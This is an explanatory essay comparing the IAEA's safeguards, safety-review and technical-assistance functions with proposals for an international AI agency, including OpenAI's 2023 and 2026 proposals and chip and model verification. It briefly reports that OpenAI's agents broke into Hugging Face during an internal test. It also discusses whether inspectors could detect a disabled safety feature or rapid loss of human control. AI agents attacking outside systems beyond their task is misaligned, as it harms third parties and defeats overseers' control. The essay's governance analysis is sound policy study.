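# Safeguards, safety and assistance in proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

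## What the IAEA does and how its functions differ

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957, that now has 180 member states. It is best known for safeguards, the measures by which its inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For safety, it sets standards for preventing accidents and, when a government asks, sends foreign experts to review how a plant or regulator meets them. It also gives assistance, which it calls technical cooperation, by providing training, equipment and advice to states that want to use nuclear technology in hospitals, farming or power generation. Its smaller nuclear security programme helps states protect material and plants against theft and sabotage, and is mostly advisory.

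"IAEA for AI" is shorthand for an international body that would do for artificial intelligence what the IAEA does for nuclear technology. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that calls for global AI governance grew after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023. The phrase may refer to any of the Agency's jobs, which differ in how much choice they leave states. A state with a safeguards agreement in force cannot lawfully refuse a routine inspection, whereas a safety review takes place only if the state wants one, and states apply for assistance.

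### The Statute of 1956

The Agency grew out of a speech that US President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the United Nations General Assembly in December 1953. His proposal, Atoms for Peace, combined sharing civilian nuclear technology with checks to keep weapons from spreading. Röhrlich adds that the plan was also a way to legitimize nuclear technology despite its risks and to turn public attention from its military uses to its peaceful ones.

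The Statute of the IAEA, its founding treaty, opened for signature in October 1956. Article II gives the Agency two aims: to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that its help does not further any military purpose. Article III sets out the Agency's functions for pursuing these aims. The first four paragraphs of Article III.A cover assistance (research, supply, exchange of information and training), the fifth covers safeguards, and the sixth covers safety.

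Paragraphs III.A.5 and III.A.6 of the Statute apply in much the same cases. Under both, the Agency applies its rules to whatever it has supplied or supervised. It applies them to anything else only on request, either from the parties to an arrangement between states or from a single state for its own nuclear activities. The Statute does not oblige a member to accept inspections of a reactor it built by its own means, so membership alone brings no inspections. This matters for proposals in which states simply "join" an agency for AI.

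Articles XI and XII set out what a state conceded in exchange for help. Suppose a government in 1960 wanted a research reactor and its fuel through the Agency. It would submit a request explaining the project's purpose and extent, and the Agency could send experts to examine the plan. The Board of Governors, the group of member states that directs the Agency's work, would then weigh whether the project was feasible, whether the health and safety standards were adequate, and what poorer regions needed. If the Board approved, the government would sign an agreement not to use the assistance to further any military purpose and to accept safeguards on the project.

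Article XII of the IAEA's 1956 Statute combined safeguards and safety inspection, which were separated in later practice. The Agency could examine a reactor's design to check that it would not serve a military purpose, that it met health and safety standards, and that safeguards would work there. It could also require the operator to observe its health and safety measures. Its inspectors had "access at all times to all places and data" necessary to determine compliance with both the no-military-use undertaking and the health and safety measures. The Statute therefore provides for binding international safety inspection, but only for projects in which the state had asked the Agency for something. The penalty was accordingly that the Agency could suspend its help and take back the materials and equipment.

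Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and informs all member states, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Agency can curtail assistance and suspend a state's membership privileges, but it cannot impose sanctions of its own. According to the foreword of the IAEA's printed edition of the Statute, member states have amended it three times, each time changing only Article VI, on the Board's composition, so Article XII still reads as it did in 1956.

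### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the "exclusive purpose"

Since 1970, Article III.1 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has obliged every non-nuclear-weapon state that joins to accept safeguards on its nuclear material, whoever supplied it. The state owes this duty to the other parties to the treaty and concludes an agreement with the IAEA to carry it out. The Board asked the Director General to base negotiations on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. An agreement that follows this text is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and it places all the state's nuclear material under IAEA verification.

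Under the opening paragraph of IAEA document INFCIRC/153, a state accepts safeguards on all source or special fissionable material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, "for the exclusive purpose of verifying" that none of it is diverted to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The first article of the IAEA's standard agreement repeats this wording.

Compared with Article XII of the Statute, this formula extends safeguards from single projects to the whole country, but narrows both their purpose and the list of forbidden uses. An IAEA paper for its General Conference describes the extension as a shift from arrangements for particular facilities to a system for the full fuel cycle, from fresh uranium to spent fuel. The purpose no longer includes health and safety. The Statute rules out any military purpose, but INFCIRC/153 rules out only nuclear explosives. A state may therefore take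 material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine, after making arrangements with the Agency.

This looks like a sensible trade. A state lets inspectors track all of its nuclear material, year after year, and in return gets a promise that they will investigate only one question. West Germany and Japan, which had nuclear industries to protect, worried about industrial espionage while the terms were being negotiated. The outcome fits Röhrlich's general remark that governments built the non-proliferation system from what they could agree on, which was seldom the option with the fewest loopholes.

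In 1991, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a weapons programme that had run alongside the country's declared and inspected nuclear programme. The Agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which helps inspectors look for undeclared activity. The Board approved its model text in 1997 as INFCIRC/540. A state that accepts a protocol declares much more, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of certain sensitive equipment. Inspectors may ask for access to these places, normally at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. The state may arrange the visit to protect commercial secrets. The NPT does not require states to sign the protocol.

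The NPT does not require its five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept IAEA safeguards. Each has voluntarily offered a list of facilities, from which the IAEA chooses which to inspect. In Britain, the IAEA designated four facilities on two sites and carried out 31 inspections there in the reporting period, according to the *Safeguards annual report 2025* from ONR, the British nuclear regulator. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are mostly American and Chinese. If an AI agency copied the NPT's division of duties, inspections of its most important subjects would therefore be voluntary.

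A state can also withdraw its consent to comprehensive safeguards by leaving the NPT, because its safeguards agreement lasts only while it is a party to the treaty. It may leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

### How inspectors verify

Verification begins with bookkeeping. The state declares the design of each nuclear facility and how much material it holds, and each facility keeps a ledger for one or more "material balance areas". From time to time the operator takes stock and the inspectors check the result. The sum they are interested in is

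MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X what has come in, Y what has gone out, and PE the physical inventory at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". At a reactor, where fuel comes in assemblies that one can count, it should be zero. At a plant that handles powders and solutions it hardly ever is, because every measurement has an error, and the inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than the errors can explain.

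The Agency judges how large a gap matters using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. Its safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A spent fuel assembly from a common type of power reactor holds four to five kilograms of plutonium, so two missing assemblies would amount to about one significant quantity. The Agency's technical goal is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity soon enough for somebody to act on it.

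Inspectors are away from a given plant most of the year, so seals and cameras cover the gaps. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors do not need to repeat their earlier measurements. Under a comprehensive agreement, they routinely have access only to records and agreed "strategic points" in the plant, which is much narrower than the access to "all places" in the Statute. The state gets a week's notice of a routine inspection at an ordinary power reactor, though the Agency may make some visits unannounced. The state can object to a particular inspector, and its officials may accompany the inspectors. How well safeguards work also depends partly on the plant's builders. World Nuclear News' *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, an article by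 an IAEA safeguards evaluator, recommends planning for safeguards while a plant is being designed, since adding them later can require costly changes.

The IAEA's safeguards work in 2025 involved nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and more than 24,000 seals. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) takes these figures from a video the Agency showed at the symposium. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic news report on the Agency's yearly statement, adds that the verifications took place at over 1,400 facilities and other locations, which is an average of roughly two per location. El Balad puts the number of states at 190. Xinhua puts it at 191, which matches the IAEA's count of states with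 agreements in force in mid-2025.

The conclusions the Agency can draw from this work depend on which agreements each state has signed. Of the 190 states in El Balad's account, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 138 of these also had Additional Protocols. For 75 of the 138, the Agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency WAM, describes this "broader conclusion" as the highest level of assurance the IAEA gives. For the other 63, and for 32 states without a protocol, the Agency could conclude only that the material they had declared had remained in peaceful activities.

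The IAEA drew no conclusion for another 11 states. These states have "small quantities protocols", which suspend most safeguards procedures where there is little or no nuclear material, and their protocols still follow an old text that gives the Agency too little information to draw a conclusion. According to the IAEA, there had been 15 such states the year before, and the number fell as Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia amended their protocols. Even in its most binding function, then, the Agency needs a government's consent to see more.

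Safeguards problems go to the Board. Under INFCIRC/153, it can act if it finds that the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, so inspectors do not have to find a bomb. The next steps still follow Article XII.C, which the Board of the IAEA (2026) cited in its June resolution on Iran. The Security Council decides on any sanctions, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto there.

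### Safety standards and invited reviews

The safety function has a weaker legal basis. Article III.A.6 authorises the Agency to establish standards "for protection of health and minimization of danger to life and property". These apply to its own operations and the projects it assists, and to other activities only when those concerned request it. Many governments write the standards into national law, but the Agency cannot make them do so. The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* is the top-level document in the set. The Agency's staff started drafting meetings for it in 2000 and sought a broad consensus to make sure that all member states held the principles. This process is slow, but it suits an organisation that has to persuade people to follow its rules. The document's joint sponsors include the International Labour Organization and the nuclear agency of the OECD.

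The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a binding treaty in force since 1996, requires its parties to maintain laws and a regulator for their land-based civil nuclear power plants, and to keep the regulator's functions separate from those of bodies that promote nuclear energy. About every three years, each party submits a report on how it meets its obligations, and the other parties read it and ask questions at a review meeting. The convention provides for no inspectors and no penalty for a poor report, because its drafters counted on states being uncomfortable explaining a weak record to their peers.

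Foreign experts enter nuclear plants on missions that governments invite. The best-known kind is the Operational Safety Review Team, which looks at how a power station is run. Another, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, examines the national regulator. Both are peer reviews, in which the team compares what it finds with the IAEA's standards and recommends improvements. A follow-up mission usually returns after a year or two to see what has changed. Governments do not have to invite a mission or follow its advice.

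Such reviews can nonetheless examine a plant more deeply than safeguards do, because a manager who expects help has more reason to point out weak spots than one who expects a report to the Security Council. Greater legal compulsion therefore does not always mean greater intrusiveness (how much an outside body may see, how often, with how much notice and at what risk to secrets).

Nuclear security is closer to safety than to safeguards, in that states remain responsible for guarding their own material while the Agency offers guidance and, on request, advisory missions. Much of the funding for this work comes from donors. In a statement on the Agency's draft budget for 2027, the EU complained that the security work relies too heavily on funds from outside the regular budget.

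### Technical cooperation and the money

Technical cooperation also starts with a request. A government agrees with the IAEA on national priorities, proposes projects, and receives expert visits, fellowships, training courses and equipment. Much of this work does not involve reactors. Current initiatives include Rays of Hope, for cancer care, and Atoms4Food, for food security. Article III.C of the Statute forbids the Agency to attach political, economic or military conditions to its assistance that are incompatible with the Statute.

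The Statute's own conditions apply to technical cooperation. In an assistance agreement, the recipient promises peaceful use and agrees to meet the Agency's safety standards and, where relevant, to protect material physically. If the recipient already has a safeguards agreement, the Agency relies on it for the project. A project may need no safeguards if it involves nothing that anyone could divert. Technical cooperation thus still combines Article XII's safeguards and safety requirements, but in a milder form and only for the project. Scholars disagree on whether civilian nuclear assistance has made weapons programmes more likely.

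The Statute also provides for the functions to be funded differently. Members pay for safeguards through assessed contributions, on a scale modelled on that of the United Nations, while assistance depends heavily on voluntary payments. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the operational regular budget for 2026 at €436.1 million. Of this, €171.4 million (39 per cent) goes to verification, 10 per cent to safety and security together, and 7 per cent to managing technical cooperation. The last figure excludes the technical cooperation programme itself, which is outside the regular budget and expected to total €129.1 million. Together, the programme and its management costs come to about €160 million, not far below the amount for verification.

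Member states disagree over these shares. The EU argues that safeguards are legal obligations and that the Agency must have the money to fulfil them. The G77 (2026), the main caucus of developing countries at the United Nations, objects that both the regular budget and the technical cooperation allocation are below what it considers necessary. An AI agency with a similar range of work would probably face a similar dispute.

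### Three visits to one reactor

Three IAEA teams could visit the same power reactor in a non-nuclear-weapon state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in the same year.

A safeguards inspector visits first, while the operator is refuelling the reactor. The Agency scheduled the visit under the state's agreement, without a request from the plant or the government, and a refusal would itself be a matter for the Board. The inspector counts the fresh fuel assemblies, checks serial numbers against the ledger, looks into the spent fuel pond, examines seals and collects the camera recordings. The mandate does not cover the state of the emergency cooling pumps. The findings go to the Agency's safeguards department, and the state learns the result. The Board and the public see only broad conclusions, since the Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. If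 two assemblies are missing and nobody can explain why, the case may reach the Security Council. If everything is in order, the operator gets only the right to continue operating, and the state gains some credibility with its neighbours.

The safety team arrives some months later at the government's invitation, probably made more than a year before. Its dozen or so members, many of them from power stations in other countries, stay for two or three weeks. They watch shift changes, read maintenance records, interview operators and go through the emergency plans. They look closely at the cooling pumps but have no reason to count fuel. Their report goes to the host government, which can ask the Agency to keep it confidential. If they find the pumps in bad repair, they recommend that the operator fix them, but the IAEA cannot order the repair. The national regulator can order a shutdown under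 national law.

The third group of visitors is an assistance mission. The government has applied for a project on the ageing of reactor components, and two experts come to train the plant's engineers and advise on buying testing equipment. They see what the engineers show them. Their report goes to the people running the project, in the ministry and in Vienna, and probably leads to a second course or a delivery of instruments. The state clearly gains by letting these experts in, though the Agency could withdraw the help if the state misused it.

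The IAEA's safeguards inspectors, safety reviewers and technical assistance staff may well visit the same plant, but they do different work. A plant can account for all its nuclear material and still be badly run, or be well run and have two fuel assemblies missing.

### Questions for any proposal

The three visits differ on six points, and the same points serve to sort proposals for AI.

1. What does the outside body check? At the reactor it was the whereabouts of material, the quality of operation, or a need for training. For AI it might be the amount of compute (the processing that goes into training or running a model), the behaviour of a finished model, or a company's working practices.
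2. Who triggers the check: the agency, the host, or another state with a suspicion?
3. Can the inspected party refuse a given visit, and can it leave the arrangement altogether?
4. Who sees the result? A confidential report invites candour, but it does little to reassure a rival state.
5. What is the penalty, and who imposes it?
6. What does the inspected party receive? It may get technology, advice or a good name, or only the assurance that others accept the same check.

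A proposal need not copy the IAEA's arrangements, some of which would suit software poorly. But it conflates the Agency's functions if it takes the authority of one and the subject matter or acceptability of another without saying so. Suppose a proposal calls for inspectors "like the IAEA's" to test whether AI models are safe, and cites the Agency's 180 members as evidence that governments would agree. The inspectors' authority comes from safeguards, but safety testing belongs to a function that works by invitation, and many member states value the Agency chiefly for its help with cancer care or power plants. The comprehensive safeguards agreements that states signed under the NPT contain no such combination.

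Bundling means openly combining distinct functions in one agreement or agency, with the terms of each stated. The project agreement of 1956 did this by setting out in one document what a government would get, what the inspectors would look at and what the government would lose by cheating. National regulators also bundle functions. The United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator has developed a single inspection framework for safety, security and safeguards, WAM reports. It can do so because a state has authority over all three on its own territory. An international agency has only the authority that states have given it for each function, so anyone who wants to bundle functions for AI has to obtain states' consent to each one. That is harder than borrowing the IAEA's name, but possible in principle.

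AI companies also use the word "safeguards", but they mean the filters, trained refusals and account monitoring that keep users from getting dangerous help from a model. "Model protections" is a less confusing name for these measures, which a company applies to its own product and which verify nothing to outsiders. A company's model protections can be excellent or almost absent, whether or not it admits inspectors. News coverage also confuses nuclear safeguards with nuclear safety. The heise online article *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* refers to safety in its headline, but it deals in part with IAEA inspectors who had to leave Iran, where their job was to keep track of uranium rather than to check equipment such as cooling pumps.

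## OpenAI's proposal for an international inspecting authority

On 22 May 2023, about six months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post about AI systems that outperform human experts in most fields. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build such systems. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would be subject to an international authority. The post lists the authority's powers in one sentence, which ends with "etc." The table compares each listed power with what the IAEA may do.

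| Power in OpenAI's post | Nearest IAEA function | What the IAEA may do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Safeguards | Enter without an invitation, but only to check nuclear material |
| Require audits | Safeguards for quantities, safety for working practices | Examine material accounts as of right; review practices by invitation |
| Test for compliance with safety standards | Safety | Set standards; review on request, or as a condition of its own assistance |
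| Restrict deployment | None | Refuse or withdraw its own assistance |
| Control levels of security | Nuclear security | Give guidance and, on request, advice |

The power to compel inspections in this list comes from safeguards. A company whose project crosses the threshold would have to admit the inspectors. But most of what they would examine belongs to safety, which the IAEA reviews by invitation. OpenAI does not mention this difference, and a reader who knows the IAEA only as the "nuclear watchdog" could easily assume that it already has such powers over reactors. This is a mild case of conflation, because the post openly lists what the new body would do. It omits that governments have never given the IAEA most of these powers.

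The closest precedent is the project agreement of 1956, under which a state accepted compulsory safety inspections because it wanted a reactor. OpenAI's authority would have similar powers of inspection but nothing to offer in exchange. The founders expect superintelligence to bring enormous benefits, but they do not propose access to it as a reward for compliance.

Restricting deployment is a regulator's power. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that Altman has also suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, modeled on the agency that regulates American nuclear plants. That agency can keep a reactor shut because Congress gave it authority over reactors in the United States. No international body has comparable authority over a foreign company, and OpenAI's post does not explain how one would get it. OpenAI suggests that companies first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily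 and that individual countries then implement it. Neither step would give inspectors from abroad a right of entry, because that would require a treaty.

The founders set some limits. They say the authority should focus on existential risk and leave countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say, and that projects below the threshold should need no licences or audits. But their list of the authority's powers ends with "etc.", whereas comprehensive safeguards agreements have a single "exclusive purpose".

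### Altman's later versions

Altman has continued to cite the IAEA, but for different functions. OODA Loop quotes him in India in 2023 describing it as a case where the world had put "guard rails" on a very dangerous technology, which could refer to any of the agency's functions. A year later, he called for new models of global AI governance in a *Washington Post* op-ed while presenting AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian states, according to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*.

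Altman returned to the comparison at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he said the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that he wanted a body similar to the IAEA for international coordination and rapid response. Coordination and rapid response are closer to safety than to safeguards. Under a 1986 convention, the IAEA passes on states' warnings of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, a service that requires no inspectors.

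In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told reporters that the United States could use its lead to build a global body that might include China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) likens this body to the IAEA, which it describes as setting safety standards to prevent weapons. That description merges setting safety standards with preventing weapons, two functions that have different legal bases. In 2023, AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* similarly introduced the IAEA as an agency created to manage the safe use of nuclear power, then listed the inspections and audits that OpenAI wanted.

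OpenAI's proposals of June 2026 differ in how much power they give an outside body. On 2 June the company published a blueprint for American federal law under which an evaluator would assess models. The evaluator could not block their deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out, whereas the authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 could have restricted it. Later in June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes a passage saying that one of the organisation's goals should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The IAEA has no power to slow a country's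 civilian nuclear programme.

OpenAI's proposal first included assistance on 1 July 2026, when Altman called in the *Financial Times* for an international forum led by the United States. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Altman named the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models. This proposal is closer to the IAEA's 1956 Statute than the 2023 post was, because participants would receive access to the technology. SiliconANGLE adds that it is unclear how the rules would be enforced, since outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

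Altman spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid reporting of incidents and said that companies should not train models without a strong case that the models will stay under human control. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that competing countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before. The United States opposed a global regulatory body at the same meeting, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*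 (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

The function Altman proposed has therefore changed. In 2023 he wanted an international authority with compulsory powers. By September 2026 he was asking mainly for shared safety standards, with countries to "verify compliance". They would be verifying conduct under a safety standard, which is much harder to check than the quantities that safeguards measure.

### Checking the compute

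One measure in OpenAI's 2023 proposal, tracking compute and energy use, resembles the accounting of nuclear material. The founders wrote that it "could go a long way" towards making an agency workable.

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and on average the chips achieved 40 per cent of that speed. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

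100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The number of chips is the easiest part to check. An inspector can compare serial numbers with delivery records, open a sample of the racks and put seals on the rest. As with fuel assemblies, any difference between the count and the records needs an explanation. To work out the chips' speed, the inspector must know both their type and the number format the company used, since many chips run about twice as fast at lower precision. Meter readings and job records give the dates.

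Utilisation is harder to check because the evidence is in the company's own logs. If true utilisation was 60 per cent, the total rises to about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. An inspector without the logs can still calculate a ceiling of 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP by assuming that every chip ran at full speed throughout. A ceiling about two and a half times the declared total may be good enough for some purposes.

Electricity use gives inspectors a rough check from outside the site. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site draws 140 megawatts and uses about 300 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. A grid operator would notice a customer of that size. But chips that answer users' questions also consume power, so an inspector could not tell from the electricity bill whether the company was training a model. The inspector would need job records for that, and would also have to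 check whether a second data centre had contributed to the same run.

Losing a small share of the chips matters less than losing two fuel assemblies from a reactor. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips went missing, whoever had them would need almost 25 years to repeat the training run with the chips working at the same rate. The comparison is rough, since better methods may achieve the same result with less compute, but it suggests that an inspectorate for runs of this size could tolerate some errors in the chip records.

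In a check of this kind, inspectors would visit the company's building, put seals on some equipment and read certain logs. They would learn how large the company's computing cluster is and how well it runs, which competitors would like to know, but they would not need access to the model itself.

### Checking the model

A total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP does not show whether a model is safe. Two companies could use that much compute to train models, but only one of the models might reliably refuse to help with biological weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of a study by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart separates three things an outside body might want to know: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI can do. The calculation above deals with the first two.

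For the third, inspectors would want a version of the model with the filters switched off, because the protections on the public version may hide abilities that a determined user could bring out. They might also want the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, though anyone who copies the weights has the model.

Inspectors would also need training records, to see what behaviour the company had rewarded and whether the model had already been trained on the test questions. Internal evaluations would show what the company knew, including results it had not published. Inspectors could ask staff why a test stopped early or who had approved a release. Access to each of these sources would help inspectors learn more, but it would also put more secrets at risk.

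Safety testing also requires more frequent inspections than checking compute. The compute used in a finished training run is fixed, so one careful check is enough, but a safety test applies only to the version tested, and a company may alter its model the following week. Safety tests also give less definite results than chip counts, on which two inspectors should agree. Evaluators may disagree about whether a model's behaviour is acceptable, and they have no agreed threshold equivalent to the 8 kilograms of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards.

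The international authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have needed to see as much as the IAEA's invited safety reviewers do, but it would also have had the power to restrict deployment afterwards. Managers who face such restrictions have a reason to hide weaknesses, so the authority would have to inspect more thoroughly and more often than the reviewers to learn as much. Its safety tests would therefore be much more intrusive than counting chips, and states could agree to a chip count but refuse the tests.

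According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), how much verification governments would accept depends on how much countries distrust each other, how worried a government is about advanced AI, and which risks worry it most. The paper also sorts methods partly by whether the suspected state has to approve them. Inspecting a model's weights requires its approval, for example, while photographing a data centre by satellite does not.

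### Which IAEA tools carry over

Most comparisons between the IAEA and a possible AI agency look at the organisations as a whole. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools that the Agency's safeguards department uses to evaluate states and looks for an equivalent of each in compute and in model development. She takes no position on whether there should be an "IAEA for AI". Many of the tools depend on measuring nuclear material and have no direct counterpart, because chips and models leave nothing like the traces of enriched uranium that a cotton swab can pick up. Others work with documents and could be applied to AI.

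The most promising of the three tools Krawec discusses at length is the Agency's Open Source Information System. Twice a day, this database collects new reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance, then an analyst confirms or discards it. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI from model releases, patents and hardware shipping data. Krawec rates this as highly feasible, largely because it requires nobody's consent.

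She puts voluntary reporting in the middle. States may tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or may report more often. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results, and could also report incidents, outside audits and detailed results of attempts to make the model misbehave. This comparison moves from safeguards to safety, because a state's extra report on uranium exports helps inspectors track material, while a company's report on misuse helps others judge its conduct. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, states that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

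Krawec gives her lowest feasibility rating to the physical inventory listing, an itemised account of all nuclear material at a facility, because no body has the power to demand an equivalent list for AI. In principle, the tool adapts well. A data centre operator would list its chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment, and submit the list in confidence. Across Krawec's three examples, feasibility falls as the need for consent rises. The inventory listing is the most similar of the three to the chip count above, and it has the greatest need for an agreement between governments.

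She recommends combining several kinds of information, as the IAEA does when it compares a state's declarations with its own inspections and open sources. For AI, a false inventory might conflict with shipping records or thermal images of the data centre.

### The objections and Brundage's reply

Several critics answered OpenAI within weeks, and most of them took its proposal to be about safeguards. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. States built the non-proliferation system because they agreed on what they feared, and he expected no collective action on AI without a similar consensus. This is an objection to compulsory inspection, which requires governments to give up a good deal. It is weaker against safety standards, since a government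 can want reliable hospital software whatever it thinks about extinction, and it barely applies to assistance. The break-in at Hugging Face has since weakened part of the objection by giving governments a concrete case of AI agents attacking an outside company. But American opposition at the Security Council suggests that the consensus he thought necessary is still missing.

Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* reports that Stewart also pointed out that AI is intangible and dominated by private companies. The point about companies seems weaker, since private firms run many nuclear plants and safeguards apply to them through their governments.

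In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, and Patricia Lewis, a former research director at the think tank Chatham House, argue mainly that safeguards would not work for AI because it is intangible. They write that nuclear weapons require special materials with measurable signatures, and inspectors can find the tiniest traces of them, whereas AI is general-purpose software that anyone can copy.

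They do not object to the safety function. For AI products they prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, strict audits and risk assessments. Such a regulator would have two of the five powers on OpenAI's list, audits and limits on deployment. At the international level they want an agency inspired by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, to collect evidence and inform negotiations. They reject the whole nuclear model in their title, but their technical argument applies only to the tracking of material, and it holds only if chips cannot be tracked in place of uranium.

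Mike Watson, in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*, takes a harsher view of the precedent. If the alarmists are right about AI and respond with an IAEA-style solution, he writes, "then we're already doomed". He is criticizing the Agency's results, and therefore its safeguards, which exist to prevent one particular outcome. Its safety reviews and cancer projects could be excellent even if its safeguards had failed completely. Afina and Lewis think the safeguards have been extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception, though they concede that the Agency failed to turn North Korea back. Watson's argument still has some force despite that record, because an inspectorate that usually succeeds is not good enough if a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal.

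A later critique, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), objects to the nuclear framing itself, arguing that it inflates expectations and distracts from sector-specific rules. This objection applies to the name at least as much as to any one function.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom the founders thanked in their 2023 post, wrote the best-known reply on the technical point. His *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* defines such a body by two features, access and credibility. Access covers both the chip count and the safety test. The body would know where the biggest data centres are, check that chips and model weights do not leave them unnoticed, and audit the AI systems there against safety and security standards. Credibility means that almost everyone trusts its expert staff to report only facts.

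Brundage argues that chip supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and only one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, but there are nine nuclear powers. The United Nations brief puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at about 90 per cent. Brundage's comparison is a little uneven, because it compares chip makers with owners of nuclear weapons, but it does counter the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck. An agency could register chips as they leave the factory and track them to the data centre. It could not retrieve a model whose weights somebody had already published, so Afina and Lewis's concern about open-source AI still applies.

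Brundage is more doubtful about oversight after the chips arrive. He thinks inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but hardly of the top thousand. They might also find it very difficult to tell whether a company had disabled an important safety feature that was slowing down its work on automated AI research. Nuclear negotiators try to keep a state about a year away from a bomb, which leaves time to respond if it changes course. Brundage warns that some dangerous changes in AI might take hours or even seconds. He hopes AI auditors could help watch for them, but doubts that anyone yet knows which risks this would work for.

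## Proposals made at the United Nations

On 12 June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI published its post, UN Secretary-General António Guterres held a press briefing in New York about disinformation on digital platforms. An Associated Press reporter asked whether the UN should bring governments together over AI. In a long answer, Guterres said he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA.

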